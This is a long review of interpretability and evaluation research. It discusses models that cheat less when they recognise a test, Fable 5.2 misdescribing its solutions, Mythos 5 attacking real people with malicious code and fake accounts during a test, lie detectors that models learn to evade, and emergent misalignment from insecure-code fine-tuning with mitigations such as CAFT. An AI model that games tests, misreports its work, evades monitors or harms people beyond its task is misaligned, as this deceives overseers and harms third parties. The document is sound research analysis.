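If people can't trust tests, they have to rely more on monitoring models in use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has found that this is getting harder too. Typically, one AI agent monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

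People can sometimes measure how recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour without steering the model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on one task, and the 34% may be too low if the model already suspected a test without the added line.

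On a wider benchmark of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable also exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task and sometimes misdescribed its solutions. peralice tentatively thinks the two models lie and exploit weak grading about equally often. If so, the benchmark exaggerates the difference between them.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated.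 It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model suspects it is in a simulation. Safety teams also can't assume that tests always make a model look better than it is. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better because it suspected a test, but Mythos 5 treated a similar suspicion as a reason to go ahead with the bad behaviour.

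According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

### A high score for the wrong reason

Researchers can also spoil a proxy by trying too hard to do well on it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only open admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now" before it lies. Such a detector could catch 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark but only 5 in 100 of the lies that a scheming model would tell, because few of those would contain an admission.

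| Detector | Lies caught on the benchmark | Scheming model's lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every admission and nothing else | 90% | 5% |
| Catches 60% of lies of any kind | 60% | 60% |

The benchmark ranks the worse detector first. If researchers try 50 versions and keep the one with the highest score, they will probably keep one that relies on admissions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. The problem gets worse if a company trains its model until the detector stops flagging lies, because the model may keep lying and learn only to stop admitting it.

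The team advises researchers to keep asking how the proxy task could diverge from the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to change the task if it stops tracking the goal. This is good advice but hard to follow, because researchers chose a proxy when they couldn't test the real thing. Using several proxies with different weaknesses would help. For lie detection, the team suggests looking for lies that nobody planted, for example when someone asks a model whether it faked its test results. Researchers would first have to establish that the model was lying and not just mistaken. A detector that does fairly well on both planted and natural lies is probably a better choice than one that does extremely well on only one kind.

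### Whether the score replaces understanding

Choosing better tasks would not fully address yogesh's worry that scores could crowd out understanding, because researchers could still come to treat whatever a score implies as understanding.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post has a related worry about the goals themselves. Work on stopping models from behaving differently when they are tested could help engineers fix those models, but it could also become an effort to produce evidence that persuades politicians and the heads of AI companies, which is a different project from making a model safe.

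The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In the hidden-goal game, players win by working out something true about the model, although the searches through the training data show that they can do this without studying its activations. Researchers can also use an explanation of a behaviour to make a prediction. For example, if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests.

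The team wants such predictions to be about behaviour, not just interpretability's own concepts. Finding an SAE feature that seems to represent recognising tests is weaker evidence than finding that a direction made from test-related prompts changes how often the model blackmails.

This answers part of the objection. Researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, but yogesh is predicting what they will choose when a better score is easier to show. The team's favourite example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, partly supports yogesh's prediction, because the team says this work used the model's internals mainly for control, not understanding.

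Anthropic tried to connect the steering to the model's ordinary behaviour. Its researchers had the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 respond ten times to each of the 100 scenarios, without steering, and checked whether four features related to tests could separate the responses with misbehaviour from those without. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features did only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests seems to affect how the model normally behaves, but these features explain only a small part of why it misbehaves in some responses and not others.

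## Judge research whose use may come later

Suppose researchers discover that the hotel network represents the months of the year in a circle, with December next to January. The finding is rather surprising, but the hotel chain has no use for it, and nobody can name a safety problem it would help with. A funder still has to decide whether the research should continue.

People who would fund research with no visible use argue that nobody can tell in advance which findings will prove useful, so a field that supports only work with a visible use will miss some of its best discoveries. They don't usually claim that every finding will prove useful.

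### Galileo's telescope

Bau makes this argument using the history of the telescope. In 1600, craftsmen on the Venetian island of Murano were grinding their unusually clear glass into lenses for spectacles. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard about it the next year, built one within days, and soon improved the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed Venice's senators ships fifty miles away, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to keep making practical tools but also to explore questions with no immediate use.

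One reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, because he had long been thinking about the great scientific disputes of his time and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and added more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. Another reader suggested that Galileo was curious because the telescope might give definite answers to questions people had only been able to speculate about. With these corrections, the story supports pursuing an important question with an instrument that might settle it, but the work on the circle of months isn't obviously an example of that.

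The story also offers some support for practical work. The spectacle trade had already produced good lenses, and Galileo had improved his telescope enough to impress the senators before he looked at Jupiter.

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post goes further, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be used. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. They would have done even worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

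This is a good reason not to demand a plan from everyone. But research that leads nowhere also has no foreseeable use, so the argument doesn't help a funder choose between two curious researchers. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI, which makes it an odd guide for anyone who thinks that progress is dangerous. The first commenter replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, and that the field stopped trying to do this when it began to pursue measurable performance. The same commenter admitted that it is easy to fit such a story to the facts afterwards.

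Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want researchers to keep track of what their findings make possible, and they accept that some findings won't make anything possible for a while.

### The case for full understanding

Researchers can have reasons besides curiosity to work on something with no present use. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues for trying to understand neural networks completely, and expects this to be useful in two ways. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal view.

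The first use is to distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it only appears to be. Gao compares this to fixing software. A programmer can add lines that print a few values and guess the fault from them, or use a debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

The second is preparing for AI systems that differ from today's. If engineers make a model behave well without knowing why their method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. The same is true of people who fix a program by changing settings until the fault disappears.

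Gao doesn't ask anyone to wait for decades without feedback, and proposes two ways to measure progress:

- **Can explanations replace features?** Researchers describe when each feature is active, use the descriptions to predict its activations, and put the predicted numbers into the network. If the descriptions are right, the network should perform as well as before.
- **Are circuits necessary and sufficient?** Researchers change the activations that their explanation treats as irrelevant and check whether the behaviour survives. In the hotel network, they might replace everything outside the "not" circuit with its average value. The network should still understand "not clean", and should stop understanding it if they disable the circuit instead.

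The strictest versions of these tests currently give every method a score of zero, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao sees an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may work harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Gao therefore wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

Gao points to much simpler circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the researchers didn't try to explain the network's other main type of layer. Gao and co-workers now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Their test is also slightly stricter, because they replace everything outside the circuit with its average over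 general text instead of over examples of the task. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

The comparison isn't quite fair, as Gao partly acknowledges. The 2022 team explained a model that already existed, while Gao's team trained new models to have few connections. Gao guesses the technique could be extended to existing models. Neurons picked at random from the new models are also much harder to interpret than those in the circuits Gao's team isolated. The next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018. That would be an achievement, but GPT-1 is far from the models that worry safety teams.

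### Whether anyone could understand it all

One commenter on Gao's post doubts that complete understanding is possible even in principle. If it means being able to answer any question about an AI system, a person would have to hold all the detail the system has absorbed from the world. Plenty of time to look up the relevant parts wouldn't solve the problem, because to be certain of an answer, the person would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Gao could settle for answers that are reliable but not certain. The commenter thinks even this is hard, because networks often compensate when someone disables a component, and asks what would still distinguish the ambitious programme from the pragmatic one if Gao accepted such answers.

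Potts is more hopeful, arguing that neural networks should be easier to explain than living things because people built them and can inspect every part, and biologists haven't given up on explaining living things. The comparison is a good argument for trying to understand networks. It is a weaker argument that we need to understand them completely, since biologists have produced many useful treatments without a complete account of a single cell.

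Another reader gives a better reason to aim high. A model trained against a detector may learn to hide its bad behaviour, so the reader expects any tool that only provides a signal to reach a limit eventually. Someone who understood how the behaviour arises could correct its cause, and might also be harder to fool. The reader would therefore call a line of research promising if it could become useful after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI, even if its current results look very limited.

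Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, tries to combine the two approaches by having an AI do the interpreting. He worries that pragmatic researchers neglect how a network builds complex ideas out of simpler ones, and that people may be unable to reach complete understanding directly. He instead proposes choosing a task that an AI assistant could do well only by learning about another network's internals, such as predicting the effect of switching off certain neurons. Researchers train the assistant on a great many examples and design it so that people can extract what it has learned.

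Steinhardt and colleagues built such a system, called a predictive concept decoder. One part reads a model's activations and reduces them to a short list of concepts. A second part receives only this list and predicts what the model will do. After training the system on ordinary web text, they trained it to answer people's questions about the model.

This gives researchers a score they can improve now by adding data and computing power, without waiting for a theory. The score could still mislead them if the assistant, like a probe on an untrained network, mostly detects which words are in the model's input.

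If the method succeeds, the assistant will have the complete understanding, and people will get answers to particular questions. That may be enough for a safety team with a specific worry. It is less than Gao wants, because the team would be relying on a second network that nobody fully understands. Steinhardt suggests rewarding assistants when their answers help people do better at a task, or asking them for claims that people can test. The second option seems safer, because under the first an assistant could also earn a reward by being persuasive.

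### Two weeks, then a test

Google DeepMind's team values curiosity but doesn't want researchers to follow it for long without checking the results. It advises them to start in a setting where a discovery is likely to matter, which usually rules out toy models and models as small as GPT-2. It then suggests that they set a deadline and explore freely until then, stopping every few days to ask what they have found. The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working.

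At the deadline, researchers look for a proxy task on which their insight makes a difference. They may choose the task after they have the insight, and the task can be as simple as predicting what an intervention will do. If they can't find such a task after a real effort, they may extend the deadline once.

The researchers who found the circle of months could probably pass the second part. They might predict that rotating the activations by a twelfth of a circle will make the network treat a December review as a January one. If it did, that would show that the circle is real and that the network uses it. But they would fail the first part, because nobody has a reason to think that how a hotel classifier represents months matters.

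Google DeepMind's team acknowledges that this approach might favour quick wins over breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much basic science the field should do. They agree that some people should follow their curiosity without a particular task in mind. But they expect that too many people already choose this work because researchers enjoy it most, so they think the next person to join the field should probably do something more practical.

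A two-week limit works well if good ideas usually show some promise within two weeks. The team bases the limit on experience and allows more time for work with slower experiments, such as designing new kinds of network. It also makes an exception for Jack Lindsey's small group at Anthropic, which explores freely and uses tasks mainly to confirm its findings. The team considers this group unusually good at exploring and doubts that most readers could safely copy its approach.

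In a talk, Marks imagined Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, justifying the theory to the head of AT&T, the telephone company whose laboratory employed him. Shannon could say that the theory is interesting, that it helps with other questions in information theory, or that it solves a problem nobody else can solve. Marks prefers the last answer, even if the problem is a toy one, and wants researchers to test their insights in the same way.

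A reader favored elegance, because it had been the best sign that information theory would be useful far from where it began. Marks considers one successful application better evidence, because mathematics is full of elegant structures with no practical use. If nobody has applied a theory after a reasonable time, its elegance isn't a strong reason to keep expecting an application. Marks allows that once a theory has several applications, another one may be weaker evidence than elegance.

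This seems right for theories that have had time to prove useful. It's less helpful for a new one, because somebody still has to decide how long a reasonable time is.

### From induction heads to Mamba

Induction heads are interpretability researchers' favourite example of a discovery that proved useful later. If a review mentions the "Hotel Bellevue" and the word "Hotel" appears again some sentences later, an induction head finds what followed "Hotel" the first time and makes the model more likely to predict "Bellevue" next.

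Potts credits this discovery with improving two later designs, H3 and BASED. Orgad and colleagues say that induction heads directly influenced a third, Mamba. All three are attempts to match the transformer, the standard design for language models, while using less computation on long texts.

A transformer can look back at every earlier word. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a running summary instead, and updates it at each word:

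sₜ = A sₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

Here xₜ is the current word, sₜ is the summary, and A and B control how much of the old summary to keep and what to add. In older state-space models, A and B were the same for every word, so the model couldn't selectively keep "Bellevue" and drop the weather. In Mamba, the update depends on the current word.

In the papers on these designs, induction heads have a real but fairly narrow role. H3's designers used two toy tasks to find out what older state-space models did badly. One was named after induction heads. The other, associative recall, requires a model to look up an item that appeared earlier alongside a given key. Mamba's designers explained why the update should depend on the word with two examples, one of them an induction-head task. The work behind BASED focused on associative recall.

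So the discovery of induction heads was useful mainly because it gave designers a test of something a good language model should be able to do. But researchers were already using associative recall as a test before anyone described induction heads, and H3's designers might have found the same weakness with that test alone.

Researchers first described induction heads in late 2021, in tiny transformers with at most two layers. Google DeepMind's advice would steer most people away from such models, so following it strictly might have prevented this discovery. But H3 appeared only about a year later and Mamba about two years later, so the example supports waiting a year or two for research to become useful and is little evidence about a programme that needs ten.

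### Counting the failures

Potts encourages discouraged colleagues by listing fields that people once considered obscure and irrelevant. The list includes number theory, which encryption now relies on; theoretical physics, which looked irrelevant before the atomic bomb; and neural networks. It also includes information theory, but that is a doubtful example because Shannon developed it at a telephone company.

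A more serious problem is that the list leaves out fields that stayed obscure, so it would look the same whether four out of every five obscure fields became important or four out of every thousand. Potts writes that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products". Testing this claim means looking for theories that led nowhere, which few people remember.

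A low success rate wouldn't settle the matter either, because one success can make up for many failures. Suppose a funder can support 100 practical projects that each cost 1 and return 1.2, for a total of 120. The same money would fund 100 exploratory projects, most of which would return nothing, but each success would return 80. Two successes would return 160, more than the practical projects, but one would return only 80. On average, the exploratory projects would return more if their success rate were above 1.5%.

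The funder would need a long time to learn that from experience. If the true rate were 2%, the funder would still have about a 13% chance of seeing no successes in 100 projects. If it were 1%, the funder would have about a 26% chance of seeing two or more, and might then conclude that exploration is worthwhile.

The citation study by Mosbach and colleagues is closer to a proper count than any hand-picked list, because it covers every paper from two major natural language processing conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus everything those papers cited and everything that cited them. Interpretability and analysis papers were cited fairly often. A random one from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation.

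To see what form this influence took, the researchers examined 456 papers from other areas that a search engine had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability and analysis papers. More than a third of the 456 proposed new methods. Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the subfield, the search engine marked 22 as highly influenced by at least one interpretability or analysis paper.

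Orgad and colleagues, who include Mosbach, later summarised the study as showing that the field's influence is mostly conceptual, and that most citations don't credit it with changes to how people train, design or evaluate models. That fits the finding that other papers mostly cite this work as background. But the summary leaves out the new methods, which the study presented as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability doesn't improve models.

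These results are limited evidence about delayed use. The researchers started from the ten most-cited papers, so they could learn what happens after a paper succeeds but not how often papers succeed. They also left out the big machine learning conferences and the blogs where much of mechanistic interpretability appears, although some survey respondents mentioned work from those places. PhD students made up 41.3% of the respondents, and only one respondent was an industry practitioner who didn't do research. Mosbach and colleagues warn that the effect of current work will become clear only later.

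Some respondents rejected the survey's question about whether interpretability was useful. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Another complained that the survey should have asked whether interpretability was the best use of limited time and money, which funders have to decide.

A study of how long research takes to be used could draw on much of the same data. The two conferences published 90 interpretability and analysis papers in 2020. Researchers could check whether anyone outside the field had used each paper after one, three and five years, and do the same for 90 papers from another area. If raters who didn't know the outcomes first scored each paper for elegance and noted whether it had solved a problem that no other method could, the study would also test Marks's claim about which of the two is the better sign.

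### Neurons that people can read

All these arguments assume that understanding networks is slow and expensive. Several results from 2026 suggest that it may be getting cheaper.

For years, many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. This idea, called superposition, is a large part of why the field turned to SAEs. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that ordinary neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and used neurons to trace circuits.

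In October, Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced superposition to the field. The circuit, from an image classifier, seemed to show the network storing a car feature among neurons for dogs. Cammarata never saw a second example and now thinks they misread the first.

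Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many that seemed to mix several concepts turned out to represent a single concept that had broadened. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

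Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) report similar evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron might seem to mix two unrelated subjects if judged only by its inputs, which include the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but it adds "John" in both cases. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't directly confirm Cammarata's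 90%, because a neuron could add one concept at a time and still add unrelated concepts on different occasions.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

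Even when neurons are readable, there can be too many of them to follow. Goodfire's technical paper showed that keeping only 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer of one model, about 7.8%, raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same standard to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to meet it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word or piece of a word rose about twentyfold. Even at 320 neurons per layer, someone would have to read 12,800 neurons at every step of a 40-layer model.

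Also, keeping those 320 activations shows only that the others hardly matter. To pass Gao's first test, researchers would have to replace the 320 with numbers predicted from the neurons' descriptions and show that the model still worked. Problems could be hidden in the 2–4% that nobody understands.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), a blog post about Goodfire's results, testingthewaters recalls that interpretability researchers set out to explain unexpected harmful behaviour and, if possible, to anticipate it. Describing what neurons do on ordinary text is a step towards that goal, but a safety team needs the descriptions to hold in untested situations.

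### What cheaper understanding would change

If exploratory projects cost half as much, the funder in the earlier example could pay for 200 instead of 100 and would need a success rate of only 0.75%. Lower costs therefore make it easier to justify research with no present use.

Being able to read many of a network's parts now also weakens one excuse for having no results. If making sense of the parts took years, researchers could reasonably ask for years before anyone tested their work, but they can try using readable parts immediately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported such tests in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published on the same day as their first post. Neurons chosen by their apparent meaning detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well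 as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. A team with labelled examples should probably still train a classifier, but a team without them can start with neurons.

Cammarata's work is a difficult case for both strict time limits and trust in elegant theories. It took many months and included returning to an old image classifier that few people would call an urgent safety problem. A researcher who had to show progress on a task within two weeks would probably have stopped. If Cammarata is right, much of the field accepted superposition for years because of a few misread examples that someone could have checked sooner.

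Even so, the teams with the most resources are becoming less patient. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved much of its effort away from its long-term plan to understand networks fully. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think.

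Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than about whether full understanding is possible. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to explain why. Claude Mythos 5.2 can also solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text may miss more.

This changes the argument about what the next researcher should do. Google DeepMind's team recommended practical work in December 2025 partly because it thought most of the field preferred basic science. A year later, two of the best-known teams have moved towards practical problems. If others follow them, the same reasoning will start to support spending five years trying to understand a small network completely.

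## One result taken through every step: removing concepts during fine-tuning

Questions about use are easier to answer for a single result than for a whole field, so this section follows one example. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) introduces CAFT, a method meant to stop a model from picking up unwanted behaviour while it learns a task. Marks and Nanda, two of the main advocates of practical work, are co-authors, so the paper also shows what they consider worth trying.

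### What insecure code teaches a model

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code can start behaving badly in conversations unrelated to code, such as by praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Each of the 6,000 training examples paired an ordinary coding request with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw, such as one that lets attackers send their own commands to a database.

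To measure misalignment, researchers ask the model open questions and have another language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that Betley and co-workers found 20% on eight selected questions but only 6% on a wider set of 48. The rate also depends on the model. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model used in the CAFT experiments, the original rate was 4.7%.

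*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. So the flaws themselves don't seem to be the cause. One explanation is that the model learns to write like someone who would hide a flaw from a user, and such a person would probably also give bad answers to other questions.

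Harmless data can sometimes change a model's behaviour too, which makes it an imperfect control. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that 104 control fine-tunes hardly changed the models' behaviour on average. But one model trained on secure code shifted by 0.275 on the benchmark's scale, more than the average gap of 0.229 between models trained on harmful data and their controls.

### How the method works

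CAFT tries to keep the insecure code and lose the rest, without changing the training data. It has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way and let it become misaligned.
2. Compare the copy's activations with the original model's to find directions that changed. These can be SAE features or principal components, which are the directions along which the numbers vary most.
3. Have a person look at the text that activates each direction and decide whether it belongs to the task or to something unwanted.
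4. Return to the original model and fine-tune it on the same data, removing the unwanted directions from its activations throughout.
5. Stop removing them and test the model.

To remove a direction d of length 1 from the activations h, the researchers compute

h′ = h − (h · d)d

If h = (3, 4) and d = (0, 1), then h · d = 4 and h′ = (3, 0). Later layers receive no information along d, so the model can't improve on the training examples by relying more on d and has to learn to write insecure code in some other way. When the removal stops, the model gets back whatever it originally represented along d, but training hasn't pushed it to rely on d more than before.

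Removing directions during training seems to work better than removing them afterward. In a similar experiment on a model trained to give harmful advice, Nadaf eliminated the misalignment by removing a set of directions during training. Removing the same directions from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

### What happened to the misalignment and the task

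*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The last column shows how often the model wrote vulnerable code when that was the task.

| Training | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not given | 39.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
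| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Misalignment fell by a factor of eight with principal components, but by less than half with SAE features. Ordinary training had raised task performance by 54 points, and CAFT kept about 83% of that gain with principal components and 88% with SAE features.

People usually describe the result as a reduction of up to tenfold. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarise it as roughly tenfold for this model and sixfold for Mistral-Small-24B, both with principal components. Nadaf objects that no single experiment produced the tenfold figure. The exact factor isn't very meaningful when the rates are this low. If each rate came from 800 answers, the fall from 4.0% to 0.5% is from 32 misaligned answers to 4, and a fall to 6 would have made the reduction about fivefold instead of eightfold. Gilligan-Lee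 and colleagues also seem to have copied the CAFT figures from the original paper instead of repeating the experiment, so differences in set-up could account for part of the gap.

### Which definition, and for whom

Under Orgad and colleagues' definition, CAFT is clearly actionable. The insight is what the directions represent, and the action is to remove some of them. Casademunt and colleagues specified the action exactly and measured its effects, so the work is high on both concreteness and validation. The clause about what people would have done otherwise is easier to apply here than usual, because nobody could have removed these directions without first finding them.

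CAFT also counts as interpretability on the narrow view, because a person has to understand the directions to choose among them. It gives no one recourse, and the finished model is no easier to predict, so it doesn't meet Barbiero and colleagues' conditions either.

Only people who can change a model's activations while fine-tuning it can act on this result. A business that uploads examples to another company's fine-tuning service can't use CAFT, although that company could. Whoever uses it has to train the model twice and find someone to interpret the activation directions between the two runs.

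### Which decision it changes

Suppose a security firm wants a model that writes vulnerable code so that it can test its scanners. Its staff will also ask the model ordinary questions. The firm can skip the fine-tuning, fine-tune in the ordinary way, or use CAFT. Suppose it would give up c points of task performance to avoid one percentage point of misaligned answers, and that the original model gives none. The options then score:

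- **No fine-tuning:** 39.9
- **Ordinary fine-tuning:** 93.9 − 4.0c
- **CAFT with principal components:** 84.8 − 0.5c
- **CAFT with SAE features:** 87.3 − 2.4c

CAFT with principal components is the best of the four options when c is between about 2.6 and 90. If c is 10, for example, it scores 79.8 against 53.9 for ordinary fine-tuning, a gain of about 26 points. Below that range the firm should use ordinary fine-tuning, which scores 85.9 against 83.8 when c is 2. Above 90, the firm shouldn't fine-tune at all. The SAE version is never the best choice, because it beats ordinary fine-tuning only when c is above 4.1, where the version with principal components scores higher still.

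A firm that uses the model only to write code might set c near zero, in which case CAFT would only make the model worse at writing code. But c might be in the hundreds for a firm that lets the public talk to the model.

### Against which alternatives

The firm could instead add harmless examples to its training data. Casademunt and co-workers themselves report, according to Nadaf, that adding 100 of them works as well as CAFT. CAFT is therefore useful only when people can't change the data, and a firm that can retrain a 32-billion-weight model can almost certainly find 100 harmless examples.

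Marks would presumably reply that the restriction represents harder cases, where people can't recognise the bad behaviour and so wouldn't know which examples to add. Under that restriction the comparison is fair, and CAFT beats ordinary fine-tuning. But emergent misalignment isn't one of those harder cases, because people discovered it by reading a model's answers.

Another alternative is inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. If the user has asked for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests a malicious author. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) presents this as simpler than methods such as CAFT because only the prompts change. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on the general version of Qwen2.5-32B, it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and two repeats also gave zero. However, the share of the model's code that was insecure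 fell from 28% to 10%, so the model also learned less of the task.

Inoculation can also hide the problem without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that an inoculated model can behave worse than an ordinary fine-tuned one when given the inoculation prompt again. A full comparison would run a similar test on models trained with CAFT.

The firm could also change how it fine-tunes. Drake and Eberstadt found that when they trained on insecure code, LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights, made 3.4% of answers misaligned, while changing all the weights made 0.3% misaligned. They suggest that a model with little room to learn relies on a bad persona it can already represent. Changing all the weights costs much more, and it didn't help with bad medical advice, which made about 22% of answers misaligned. Other defences, including those in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent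 Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), penalise the model for drifting from its original state or mix safety examples into the training data.

### Whether the understanding helped

Casademunt and co-workers tried skipping the third step. Nadaf reports that when they removed the leading principal components without interpreting them, the model lost both the misalignment and its ability to do the task. Preventing misalignment therefore didn't require understanding the directions, but understanding them helped the researchers decide which ones to keep.

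Two independent experiments compared a similar removal with the removal of random directions:

| Experiment | Ordinary fine-tuning | Chosen directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt: insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.75% misaligned | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Nadaf: harmful advice, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.7% misaligned | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The choice of direction clearly matters, but the effect of removal on the task is harder to judge. Drake and Eberstadt say that their model kept the skill, because it wrote insecure code in 8.0% of cases, against 10.4% with a random direction removed. But after ordinary fine-tuning, the rate was about 28%. If they measured all three rates the same way, removing even a random direction made the model lose much of what it had learned.

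In Nadaf's experiment, the model's score for giving harmful advice on the topic it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf used the same alignment scale to measure this and the misalignment, so a model that stops giving bad advice everywhere automatically gets zero. Giving reckless advice may also be part of the character that Nadaf removed. Insecure code is a better test of whether a method can separate a task from its side effects.

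Nadaf ran the same text through the original model twice, with prompts describing the speaker as reckless and then as careful, and used the differences in its activations. Drake and Eberstadt took their direction from the activations behind misaligned answers. Both knew what they wanted to remove, but they didn't need CAFT's third step, and no one read a list of directions in either experiment.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues went further and used no labels either. They reasoned that every insecure example shares the same malicious author, while the flaws vary from one example to the next. As training adds up its changes to the weights, the author's contribution should therefore pile up in one pattern while the task's contribution spreads over many. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once and takes the strongest pattern, uvᵀ, from the change in each weight matrix. (Here v is the direction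 the pattern reads from, and u is the one it writes to.) It then starts again from the original model and corrects each training update g:

g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

This stops the model from strengthening the pattern but doesn't delete anything it already had. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think CAFT removes too much, because a direction may have legitimate uses.

After three passes through the data, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers and 92.3% of its code was vulnerable, so the security firm should prefer GRASP to CAFT whatever the value of c. But after two passes, 86.2% of its code was vulnerable, slightly less than with CAFT using SAE features, so GRASP's advantage on the task came from the third pass. GRASP also depends on the task being varied, because if the firm wanted the model to make the same simple change every time, the strongest pattern might be the task itself.

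Nadaf found that blocking updates along directions taken from activations had no effect (26.6% misaligned with blocking, 26.7% without). This shows that a direction can work for one kind of intervention and fail for another. It doesn't contradict GRASP, which takes its patterns from the weights.

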